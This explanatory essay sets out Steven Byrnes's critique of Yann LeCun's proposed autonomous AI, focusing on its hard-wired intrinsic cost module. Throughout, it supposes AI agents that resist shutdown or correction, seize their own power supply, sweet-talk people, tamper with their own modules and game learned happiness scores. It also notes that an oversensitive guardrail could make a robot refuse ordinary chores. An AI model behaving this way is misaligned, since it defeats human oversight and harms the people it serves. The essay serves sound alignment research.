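# Steven Byrnes's critique of Yann LeCun's plan for autonomous machine intelligence

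## LeCun's proposed AI architecture and the module that sets its goals

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (version dated 27 June 2022) is a position paper that sketches an AI that learns about the world mostly by watching it, plans, and acts on built-in drives instead of outside rewards. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. On 8 May 2023 Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, replied on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what such a machine will look like. His objection concerns one module, a hard-wired function that scores how bad a situation is for the AI and so determines what the AI wants. Byrnes argues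 that nobody knows how to write this function so that a capable AI would stay under control or care about people, and that LeCun's few hints would more likely produce an AI that tries to escape control.

The technical alignment problem is the question of what code and training would make an AI try to do what its designers intend. Byrnes thinks each way of building AI has its own version of the problem, so a solution for chatbots might be useless for LeCun's design, and vice versa. For LeCun's design, the question is "exactly what code should we put into the Intrinsic Cost module", and what other choices to make, such as the training environment, to have strong reason to expect a good result. When a commenter objected that this sounded like basically the whole alignment problem, Byrnes agreed that LeCun's paper made no progress on it.

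### One decision, step by step

Suppose a household robot has to carry a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room. A module called the configurator first sets up the other modules for the task. The perception module then turns the sensor signals *x* into an estimate of the state of the world, s[0] = Enc(x). This estimate keeps the positions of the bottle and the door but leaves out the pattern of the floor tiles.

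The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T], and its first guess may be poor. The world model, the learned part that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given action, works out the consequences one step at a time: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). The cost module gives each predicted state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. The score of the whole plan is the sum over the planning horizon:

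F(x) = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor now looks for a sequence of actions with a lower total cost. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total and adjust the actions to lower it. For choices that do not come in small steps, such as which of two doors to take, the actor can use tree search or similar methods. Once the actor has settled on a low-cost sequence, the robot carries out the first action or the first few, looks again, and makes a new plan. A short-term memory keeps the states and their costs for later training.

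The world model and the cost module do separate jobs. Even if the world model predicts with perfect accuracy that a plan will smash the bottle, the prediction has no effect on which plan is chosen unless some term in the cost module reacts to smashed bottles.

Control engineers have long used this loop, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun considers the design closer to their field than to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards supplied by its environment. In his design, the scoring function is inside the agent, and the planner can calculate with it directly. Byrnes nonetheless classes the design as model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a world model and picks actions it predicts will score well. The label makes little difference to the argument, because either way the agent searches for whatever scores best under a function that somebody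 had to write.

LeCun calls this slow planning process Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2". The agent can think through only one complex task at a time because it has only one configurable world model. In the fast Mode-1, a policy module maps the state directly to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the world model or the cost. Mode-2 also trains Mode-1. After planning finds its best sequence of actions, ǎ[0] to ǎ[T], training adjusts the policy module to reduce the divergence D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])) between the planned action and the one the policy would have produced. Skills that once required planning thus become habits, and several habits can run at once. The policy can also supply the initial guess for the next round of planning. These habits still reflect the cost module because they copy plans selected using it.

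LeCun puts most of his effort into the world model. His proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses encoder networks to compress the present and future scenes into lists of numbers, and a predictor learns to compute the second list from the first. Because JEPA does not try to predict every pixel of the next video frame, the encoders can discard unpredictable details, such as the ripples on a pond. An extra input, called a latent variable, represents what remains uncertain, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. LeCun stacks these models so that a lower level predicts details a moment ahead and an upper level predicts coarse outcomes further off. An agent could then break a commute into driving to the station and catching a train, and each of those into smaller steps.

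### The cost module

The cost of a state has two parts, each a weighted sum of simpler terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired function at the centre of the dispute. Each of its terms represents one drive. TC is the critic, a trainable module that predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent needs a critic because the intrinsic cost judges a state only as it is at that moment. A robot far from its charger with a fifth of its battery left is not yet "hungry", but it soon will be. To learn this, the critic retrieves from memory a state at some past time τ and the intrinsic cost at a later time τ+δ, and training shrinks the gap between that cost and what the critic would have forecast:

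‖IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ])‖²

LeCun presents this as the simplest version, and allows for critics that predict discounted sums of future costs or distributions of them. He compares the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and the critic to fear and elation, which anticipate an outcome. The configurator can also direct the critic toward a subgoal, such as the bottle standing on the dining table, but the agent's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

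So what goes into the intrinsic cost? LeCun's suggestions, mostly from two passages, come to the following.

| Drive | What raises or lowers the cost |
|---|---|
| Pain and fear | Force overloads, electrical, chemical or thermal danger, and easily recognisable hazards such as fire raise it |
| Hunger | Low energy reserves and excessive power use raise it; a full supply lowers it |
| Caution | Wielding dangerous tools raises it |
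| Standing and walking | Standing up lowers it, in a robot with legs |
| Curiosity | New situations lower it |
| Agency | Having an observable effect on the world lowers it |
| Company | Being with people and interacting with them lowers it |
| Praise | Praise from people lowers it |
| Empathy | Joy in nearby people lowers it; their pain raises it |
| Mission | Fulfilling a particular program lowers it |

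Curiosity and agency have a technical purpose too, since they lead the agent into varied situations from which its world model can learn.

Some of the entries would be much harder to program than others. An engineer can measure hunger with a battery gauge and pain with a force sensor, but there is no such sensor for joy in a nearby person, and LeCun does not say how the module would recognise it. Byrnes guesses that it would use a frozen neural network trained on human ratings, which he calls the Prosociality Score Model.

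LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it. Otherwise, he writes, the agent might suffer "behavioral collapse" or drift towards bad behaviour. He does not spell out the reasoning, but presumably, if training could change the function that defines discomfort, the agent might find it easiest to lower the cost by no longer registering discomfort. A drive such as empathy could also weaken without anyone having decided to remove it.

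The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* so that the agent can attend to different subgoals at different times. However, LeCun sets no lower limit on these weights, and if the weight on the empathy function falls to zero, that function no longer influences the plan, even if the function itself never changes. He warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails" (an idea he later developed as guardrail objectives). He therefore suggests simple re-weighting for the intrinsic cost and keeps more flexible adjustments for the critic. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module in the proposal, and he doesn't explain how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals, leaving that for future work.

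The paper is 62 pages long, 48 of them before the references. It contains about one page in total on the content of the intrinsic cost, with a few clauses on the social drives. The section on the world model runs from page 16 to page 37. Some imbalance is to be expected, since LeCun regards the world model as the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. More tellingly, his list of what the proposal still lacks includes how to train the hierarchical world model, how to search for good actions, and how the memory and the configurator work, but not what to put into the intrinsic cost.

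### What researchers have built since

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-authored, is the largest published test of the design. The team trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on top, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of the arm's movements. The robot videos had no labels for rewards, tasks or successes.

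To give the arm a job, the experimenters show it a picture of the desired result. The planner samples possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and computes

‖P(â; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P(â; s, z) is the predicted representation of the scene after the actions â, given the arm's present position *s* and the encoded camera image *z*, and z_g is the representation of the goal picture. It keeps the best samples, draws new ones near them, and repeats. In the tests this took 800 samples and ten rounds of refinement, about 16 seconds per action. A rival planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes with a tenth of the samples.

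Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It moved the arm to the target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up an object and put it in the right place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 0% of trials on grasping and 15% and 10% on pick-and-place. This is decent evidence that planning in a learned representation works, at least on a table-top over a few seconds. But the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Prediction errors also build up over longer plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. For pick-and-place, people supplied two intermediate pictures as well as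 the final one, doing the job that LeCun assigns to the configurator.

The newer systems are smaller and faster. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a JEPA of 15 million parameters directly from pixels on a single graphics processor in a few hours (*LeWorldModel*, 2026). The training has to guard against collapse, in which the encoder gives every scene the same representation and so makes prediction trivially easy. Earlier systems used elaborate combinations of penalties or a ready-made encoder, whereas LeWorldModel needs one penalty, which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders, but still only over short horizons. Its success rate at pushing a block into position beat that of the closest earlier method by 18%, though it did worse than its rivals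 in the simplest test, moving between two rooms.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at his startup AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company and its competitors say little about their products, a criticism made in Begeek's *World models* (2026), so the published research remains the best guide to how the design has developed.

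That research does not include the intrinsic cost. LeWorldModel scores a plan by the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal, and V-JEPA 2's planner uses the distance given above. Neither has drives such as hunger, curiosity or a liking for company, or a critic that learns to forecast them. A robot planner from October 2026, described in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), also lacks these and only compares imagined states with the representation of a goal. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), on autonomous driving, lists hierarchical planning, sparser representations and world models that update during planning among recent advances, all improvements to prediction and search. So far, the experiments bear on LeCun's claims about world models, but they can neither confirm nor refute Byrnes's claims about drives, because nobody has built those drives into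 the systems.

Even a distance to a goal has been hard to get right. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, found that a representation can contain an object's exact position and angle even when these barely affect the distance the planner minimises. The planner may then rate an outcome as close to the goal when the object is in the wrong place. The researchers trained the representation so that its distances match distances in the physical quantities that matter for the task, which someone has to specify. This raised success rates above LeWorldModel's in both manipulation and navigation. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) instead proposes measuring distance along the curved surface on which the learned states lie.

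## Hunger, pain and curiosity as reasons for an AI to resist control

Hunger, pain and curiosity are the most ordinary drives on LeCun's list, and an engineer would have good reasons to include them. Byrnes argues that they would also give a capable AI reasons to escape human control. His argument depends on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to give an agent the same subgoals. Byrnes cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, gaining resources, controlling its situation and stopping anyone from changing its goals.

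Russell had put a longer version of the argument to LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. In his example, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The best policy is to press the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death. The example is set up to favor this result, since pressing the button carries no penalty and nobody retaliates, but it shows how a reward for fetching coffee can by itself give a robot a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

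Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity could each give an AI a reason to seek control over its situation. If engineers implement hunger as a check on the battery, and the AI works out that people might not want to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by sweet-talking them into doing so. Better still, it can get into a position where it can recharge without asking. An AI with a pain drive could seek power over its surroundings because people might hurt it, or might be unable or unwilling to protect it later. With curiosity, people might not provide enough novelty, and an AI that controls its own situation can find more without anyone's permission.

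### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Byrnes. A household robot can wait for people to recharge it, with a 10% risk of an empty battery, or secure its own power supply, with a 1% risk. An empty battery carries a penalty of 100, and the effort of securing a supply carries a penalty of 2.

Waiting: 0.10 × 100 = 10

Securing its own supply: 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3

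The planner chooses the second plan. It would reverse that choice only if a social term in the cost module added a penalty of more than 7 for going behind people's backs. LeCun's paper proposes social drives, but it doesn't show that they would add that much, or that they would react to this plan at all.

The margin depends heavily on the circumstances. Suppose the robot makes the effort once, the same risks recur every day for 30 days, and someone revives it whenever it runs flat. Waiting then leads to a total loss of 300 and securing the supply to a loss of 32, so a one-off penalty for securing the supply would have to exceed 268 to make the robot wait. If the risks arise on only one day, a clumsy robot for which the effort is a loss of more than 9 will wait even without social drives.

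The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who sided with LeCun in the 2019 exchange, made a similar argument against Russell. He argued that attacking people is a risky way for a robot to make sure it can fetch the coffee, because they may fight back. This is a good reason not to expect violence from a weak machine. It is a weaker reason not to expect the machine to flatter people or acquire a private charger, because these take little effort and carry little risk. Both the effort and the risk should fall further as the AI becomes more capable.

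### Deleting the drives, or treating the AI well

Byrnes expects some readers to suggest leaving these three drives out, and replies that curiosity may be essential for the AI to work at all. LeCun's own account of curiosity supports this. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes it as acting where the outcome is uncertain, watching what happens and correcting the world model if the prediction was wrong. He compares this to babies of about eight months throwing toys from a highchair to see whether they all fall. Existing robot planners manage without such a drive because they learned from recordings. A machine meant to do original science would find this harder, because it would need to learn from experiments that nobody has done or recorded. Engineers could perhaps let the AI explore in a closed environment and then switch curiosity off,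 but it would then stop seeking out what it doesn't know.

Byrnes's other, more general answer to this reply is that many goals besides these three produce the same subgoals, including goals that people would want the AI to have, such as designing a better solar cell. An AI designing a solar cell needs electricity and laboratory time whether or not it has a hunger drive. The numbers in the example above would stay the same if "empty battery" were replaced with "unfinished solar cell".

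Byrnes anticipates a second reply, that many humans are good colleagues even though they feel hunger, pain and curiosity. The reply adds that no one would have a reason to starve or hurt the AI. Byrnes answers that humans have other motives too, including kindness, friendship and a wish to follow norms. Sociopaths also get hungry and curious, but treating them kindly does not make them kind in return. They may cooperate when it serves their goals and stop when the situation changes.

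The battery example suggests that good treatment helps, but that it helps least when people most need control. If people are reliable enough to bring the risk of an empty battery below 3%, waiting becomes the better plan. But if they later decide to retire the robot and stop charging it, that risk rises to 100%, and the penalty needed to keep the robot cooperative rises from 7 to 97.

In the comments under his post, Byrnes separates two claims. The stronger is that LeCun's sketch of the intrinsic cost will "almost definitely" lead to AIs that want to kill people. The weaker is that nobody has a proposal good enough to give strong reason to believe otherwise. The argument from hunger, pain and curiosity doesn't establish the stronger claim by itself. It shows that these drives push an AI towards resisting control, so the AI could resist, but whether it does depends on what other terms are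 in the cost module and how large they are. To show that resistance is likely, Byrnes also needs to show that the social drives fail, which he argues separately. The three drives give considerable support to the weaker claim, because anyone who says the AI will be safe now has to show that the opposing terms are big enough.

### Mixed motives and the Altruism Controller

Byrnes writes that an AI with both selfish and social drives would feel "torn". He calls giving an AI both a dicey plan, and points out that ordinary people have both kinds of drive and sometimes advance their own interests at the expense of others.

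Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes's post the day it appeared with *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). H-JEPA is the stacked version of LeCun's world model. Leventov thinks the ambivalence might be useful, or even necessary for an intelligence that is both general and safe, because a totally subservient robot could be not very useful, or dangerous in the hands of people with bad aims. This is a fair point about misuse, but it doesn't address Byrnes's worry about a robot that serves nobody.

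Leventov also proposes an Altruism Controller, a module that could be part of the critic or separate from it. It would keep statistics on how much the social terms and the self-interested or practical terms contribute to each plan, depending on the situation and the level of planning. For fine movements, the practical terms normally dominate: a robot opens a kitchen cabinet because it needs to find a knife, not because people find the movement funny. For a plan covering a whole day, the social terms should normally dominate, so that people ending the day happy matters more than a full battery. The balance also depends on the situation, since a robot on a probe to another star has no people around to please.

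When the controller encounters a completely new situation, or a plan driven unusually strongly by practical terms, it triggers new planning at a higher level or calls the configurator. The configurator then adjusts the actor to try to get more social plans.

This would probably catch the crude version of the battery plan. The private charger saves the robot a lot of expected hunger but pleases nobody, which is unusual for a plan that shapes its whole day. It would be harder to catch a robot that charms the household into giving it control of the power supply. The robot would get plenty of company and praise along the way, so its plan would look unusually social, and the controller can only compare the scores that the cost module gives it.

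Leventov admits that the controller offers no ironclad guarantee. It could fail unexpectedly, or the robot could tamper with it. If the robot can tamper with its own parts, Leventov writes, "all bets are off", because it could also alter the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost. Leventov adds, reasonably, that rival approaches such as training on human feedback don't come with proofs either. Leventov also suggests critic components that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, physics, game theory and so on. Byrnes objected in the comments that he had no idea, "not even vaguely", what code would do this, even if only one person's judgement counted. The Altruism Controller is less open to that objection because running statistics are easy to program, but the difficulty lies in the social scores it would monitor.

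### LeCun's case that such an AI would be safe

LeCun has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He and Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say that it does not supply the goal. People link intelligence with dominance, they write, because humans descend from primates among whom clever individuals could rise in rank. Among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies and female orangutans do not seek dominance, while males of both species fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that AI systems had no need to evolve a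 survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

Byrnes's argument needs a planner, a goal, and a world model good enough to predict that people might get in the way. No term in his battery example rewards dominance, and an orangutan with no interest in rank will still take fruit without asking. The 2019 article is convincing as a reply to the claim that any intelligent machine will crave power, but Byrnes makes a different claim. The article also fits awkwardly with LeCun's 2022 paper. In the article, AI is safe partly because nobody has given it a survival instinct, but in the paper LeCun proposes to build in hunger, pain and "instinctive fears".

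LeCun gave a better answer in the exchange with Russell, where he said the coffee robot's interest in its own survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. That holds for a task with a clear end, but hunger comes back every day and curiosity always requires something new, so an AI with these drives would still have an interest in surviving.

LeCun's main safety proposal is the guardrail objective, a hard-wired cost or constraint meant to rule out harmful plans. LeCun's slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, describe how it works. A task objective D measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. A guardrail G, which neither training nor the task can alter, scores every state along the way:

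F = D(s[T]) + G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[T])

In LeCun's plan, the AI checks its plans against guardrails before it acts. A robot would reject a route to the dining table that runs over somebody's foot, even if the route gets it to the table. When planning has several levels, each has its own guardrails, so a plan for a trip from New York to Paris is checked both when the AI chooses an airline and when it plans the walk down to the street. LeCun contrasts this with fine-tuning a language model, which can cover the common questions but leaves a long tail of prompts that nobody trained it on. He thinks guardrails can make an AI "safe by construction".

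LeCun gave examples in August 2025, replying to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI needs something like maternal instincts. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun named subservience to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

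LeCun regards the world model itself as a further safeguard. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he warned that an agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions might be dangerous. He is surely right about accidents, but the robot in the battery example goes wrong because its world model is good enough to predict that people might leave it uncharged.

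### Which guardrails engineers can write

The kitchen-knife rule looks feasible. An engineer can write it in terms of the speed of the arm, the distance to the nearest person and the object in the gripper. The robot will sometimes fail to recognise people and knives correctly, but the engineer knows what the rule should measure and can test it.

LeCun could answer the battery example with a very large subservience guardrail only if some function could reliably detect, from a predicted state, that the robot has taken control without permission. A penalty of a million for doing so would far outweigh the 7 in that example, but it would make no difference if the function missed the plan. If the function is oversensitive, such a large penalty does harm. Even a 0.001% chance of a violation then adds an expected penalty of 10, as much as the whole risk of waiting for a charge, and the robot may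 refuse to do ordinary chores.

Checking at every level of planning helps less here than it does with knives. Asking a favour, moving a charger and learning where the fuse box is are all innocent as single steps. Their combined effect is objectionable, but a guardrail at the upper level would need a notion of legitimate control to detect it. Byrnes's problem therefore mostly doesn't affect the guardrails against collisions and burns, but it directly affects the two that LeCun names first, subservience and empathy.

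LeCun partly concedes this in his slides. His list of problems still to solve includes "Learning Cost Modules", where the idea is to infer costs from observed behaviour. It also includes planning with inaccurate world models, where the difficulty is preventing bad plans in situations the model represents poorly. A guardrail checks only predicted states, so it inherits the world model's errors.

### Safety by trial and error

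LeCun does not think the guardrails have to be right the first time. In his 2024 slides, he proposes solving alignment "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems" and compares designing objectives for machines to making laws for people and companies. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jets, and that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superpowered system will suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In an earlier Fortune interview, he said that recent incidents with AI agents were "totally preventable" results of leaky sandboxes, and that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That last remark is close to Byrnes's premise, since it describes an agent that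 causes harm by pursuing its task, without any wish to dominate anyone.

Ivan Vendrov had reached a partly similar view in July 2022, in an early analysis of what LeCun's design would mean for safety research. He expected the useful work to resemble work on self-driving cars, where engineers can understand and debug each part separately, but the interactions among the parts across a huge variety of roads require constant, expensive testing and backup systems. Vendrov was less optimistic than LeCun. He doubted that anyone could predict whether the agent's intelligent behaviour would be safe, and thought that avoiding catastrophe would depend mostly on the safeguards its operators put around it.

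Trial and error has made flying very safe, and it would catch many faults in a household robot, but the battery example shows where it could fail. Suppose securing its own power supply takes a robot 10 units of effort. The robot waits for people to charge it in every test, and the engineers approve its cost function. They then put the same function into a better robot, which needs only 2 units of effort and so secures its own supply instead of waiting. Gradual progress helps only if the engineers test near the point where the choice changes and can tell from the robot's behaviour that it has changed. They might miss the change because a robot that is sweet-talking its owners may look like a success.

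Engineers also need to be able to correct the faults they find. In 2019 LeCun argued that machines would be easier to control than people because designers can modify their objectives directly, but the design in his 2022 paper doesn't allow the intrinsic cost to be modified from outside. Both positions can hold if engineers change the intrinsic cost only between versions. Fixing a bad drive then means switching off the old robot, whose planner will evaluate being switched off using the old drives. Hunger alone might not give the robot a reason to resist, because a robot switched off with a full battery still scores well on a battery gauge. Curiosity gives it more of a reason, since it would encounter nothing new while switched off.

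## Why a learned score for human happiness may not produce kindness

Hunger, pain and curiosity would matter less if the AI also cared enough about people. In the battery example, a social penalty of more than 7 would have kept the robot waiting for its owners. LeCun's paper lists drives that might supply such a penalty, including company, praise and empathy, but gives no method for computing them. Byrnes therefore presents the Prosociality Score Model as his guess at what LeCun might have in mind, and invites LeCun to correct it.

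### Building the score

The robot first does anything at all, perhaps flailing about at random, while its camera and microphone record. Paid workers watch the video and rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with people, are people nearby feeling joy, is the robot in human company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? A weighted average turns the ratings into one number:

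P = w₁·interaction + w₂·joy + w₃·company + w₄·praise − w₅·pain

Engineers train a neural network to predict P from any frame of video, then freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost, alongside hunger, pain and curiosity. P enters the sum with a minus sign because LeCun's agent minimises cost.

Peter McCluskey, commenting under the post, doubted that LeCun would rely on human labels. He suggested that a network could learn from text and from videos of human body language by predicting what comes next, and could then rate how a person in a given situation would feel. Byrnes replied that a network trained only to predict frames can't give such a rating, because it only outputs the next frame. Another commenter proposed training a small classifier on the network's internal representations, using a modest number of labelled examples. Byrnes did not object and said he had assumed engineers would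 do something similar. This approach reduces the number of labels needed, but people still have to decide what to label.

### A high score for a terrible outcome

Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. The people are delirious and repeatedly thank the AI for leaving the drip on. He gives this scene the highest scores for interaction, joy, company and praise, and the lowest score for pain.

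An ordinary family dinner might get 8 for interaction, 6 for joy, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain. With illustrative weights of one fifth each, that makes P = 5, while the drugged ward gets 7.8. The network could predict the workers' ratings perfectly and still score the ward higher, because none of the five questions covers whether people agreed to be there.

In the comments, Byrnes calls the heroin scene an illustration, one of a nearly infinite number of odd cases in which the score would go wrong. He doesn't predict that an AI would start buying heroin, and he points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, so an intense reward doesn't by itself create a wish for it. But he thinks some failure of this general class is pretty likely. LeCun's design also makes the comparison with people less reassuring. A person who has never taken heroin has had no chance to learn from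 the reward, whereas LeCun's planner can apply the intrinsic cost directly to imagined states, so a robot would find out how well the ward scores just by considering it.

One commenter argued that, according to some moral theories, the drugged people are better off. Byrnes answered that a hedonist would have no strong reason to expect this outcome from LeCun's design either, because a search for high scores could just as well end in a state with no happy people.

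The same commenter suggested a better objective, based on how people today would judge the outcome if they were properly informed and nobody coerced or manipulated them. This would rule out the drugs, and Byrnes agrees that the paper's wording is easy to improve. Turning the better wording into code is the hard part. A worker can rate a smile in a frame of video but can't tell from that frame what informed and uncoerced people would think of the next ten years. The commenter granted that it could be hard to get an AI to pursue this objective even if the AI understood it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that he still doesn't know how to install a complicated goal, described in ordinary language, as the motivation of such an AI.

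### New situations and new plans

A neural network is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training examples. Byrnes argues that LeCun's design relies on networks handling out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those examples, in two places. The frozen score has to work in situations unlike the labelled video, and the critic, which learns to forecast intrinsic cost from the AI's past, has to work on plans unlike anything the AI has tried. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, because even a perfect critic would be forecasting a faulty score, and a faulty critic could predict a good score for a plan that will never earn one.

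Byrnes relates these problems to two standard terms in alignment research. Outer alignment here means that the intrinsic cost is low when the AI is doing what its designers intended and high when it isn't. Inner alignment means that a plan appeals to the AI to the extent that it would actually lead to a low intrinsic cost. The frozen score's trouble with new situations is one kind of outer alignment problem, and the critic's trouble with new plans is one kind of inner alignment problem. The drugged ward would be a failure of outer alignment even if the network generalised perfectly. Engineers may not need to solve outer and inner alignment separately. If they could read the trained critic well enough, they could directly compare what appeals to the AI with what they want, and an imperfect intrinsic cost would matter less.

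A commenter correctly objected that the cost module doesn't receive pixels. In LeCun's paper, it receives the state of the world as the perception module estimates it or the world model predicts it. That should prevent some errors, since a good representation would distinguish a person smiling in the room from a person smiling on a screen. Byrnes concedes that the frozen score might then cope better with new situations, but he expects labelling to become harder, because the representation may include how the AI is thinking about a scene as well as the scene itself. If someone feels physically good but is psychologically distressed, the designers would want a low cost when the AI is thinking about the comfort and a high cost when it is thinking about the distress. A worker who sees only the video can't tell which one the AI is thinking about. Leventov suggested training separate networks to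 translate the representations into text, but he didn't know how to start training them alongside the critic.

Byrnes was also confused about how an unchanging intrinsic cost could read a world model that keeps learning. The numbers that represented a person in pain last year may represent something else now. One option is to freeze the encoder, as the V-JEPA 2 team did before training its predictor. The score's inputs would then stay in a familiar format, but the AI could not develop new representations for things it had never encountered. Leventov sees immutability as a matter of degree, and would slow learning in the upper levels of the world model until people can keep up, perhaps with little change in any five-year period. That limit could be acceptable for a household robot, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an AI meant to make scientific discoveries, and a competitor could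 get ahead by letting its own AI learn faster.

Even if nobody can alter the score, it depends only on what the AI perceives or predicts. Another commenter observed that people avoid guilt by arranging not to hear about the harm they cause. LeCun's empathy term refers to joy in "nearby" people, so a robot might improve its score by leaving the room when someone starts to cry.

### How planning finds the errors

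Byrnes calls both out-of-distribution problems adversarial, with the AI itself as the adversary, because a planner searches for the lowest cost it can find, and some of the lowest costs will be mistakes. A rare error in a classifier, by contrast, may do no harm for years if nobody searches for it.

As an example of the frozen score, Byrnes describes an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they trigger the Prosociality Score Model. The AI starts making its own films and, while experimenting with the editing settings, finds that certain textures raise the score far above anything real people could produce. It then watches the result on a loop. This is harmless until the AI realizes that people might turn the film off, which gives it a reason to stop them.

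In his example about the critic, Byrnes imagines an AI that can invent new technology and so has an enormous range of possible actions. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low cost for a strange plan, the AI will rank that plan above all others and see it as a brilliant solution.

Some illustrative numbers show how the size of the search matters. Suppose the critic's errors are independent across plans and normally distributed, and the plans' true quality varies by the same amount, independently of the errors. The planner has access only to the sum of quality and error, and picks the plan with the highest sum. The last column adds a rare fault that gives one plan in 100,000 an undeserved bonus of 20. All figures are averages in standard deviations.

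| Plans compared | Most flattering error among them | True quality of the chosen plan | True quality with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

If the errors are well-behaved, more planning still leads to better plans. Half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real and half is error, so the AI is always too optimistic. The rare fault, which adds 20 to a plan's score, can remove the benefit of more planning. A planner that compares 1,000 plans encounters the fault in about 1% of decisions. A planner that compares a million encounters about ten faulty plans each time and chooses one of them, because the bonus of 20 far exceeds the best ordinary total of about 7. It therefore does no better than if it had compared only ten plans. If the fault mostly affects drastic plans, the result could be much worse.

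Byrnes's argument therefore depends on whether learned scores contain rare, very large errors. Image classifiers have such errors. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google generated images to maximise a classifier's output, and got bizarre patterns. They had to require neighbouring pixels to be similar, because otherwise the images looked like random static. LeCun's actor could find faulty plans in much the same way, since it can calculate which change in its actions would lower the cost. But it can't set pixels at will. It has to reach a state through actions that are possible according to the world model, which excludes most such images unless the robot can use a tool such as a video editor.

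The robot experiments of 2025 and 2026 give less cause for concern. V-JEPA 2's planner searches hard for actions that minimize a learned distance, and it usually put the cup in the right place, so such a search can evidently work close to the training data. Where Hu, Dubost and colleagues found misleading distances, they could correct them against physical quantities. Engineers can measure a block's position, but they have no comparable measurement of kindness for correcting a social score. The experiments also cover only short movements and simple navigation, so they can't settle what a planner that looks far ahead would do with such a score.

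If engineers discovered the AI's film, they could label it as worthless and retrain the network for the next version. Byrnes doubts that such patches would be enough, because the next search can find a different weak point. In 2023 he called robustness to deliberately chosen, unfamiliar inputs an unsolved problem in machine learning. In July 2026 he still thought that maximising a learned score leads to nonsense. If someone paid a clever person to get high marks from a language model judge, and gave her years to practise, he would expect her to become an expert at tricking the model.

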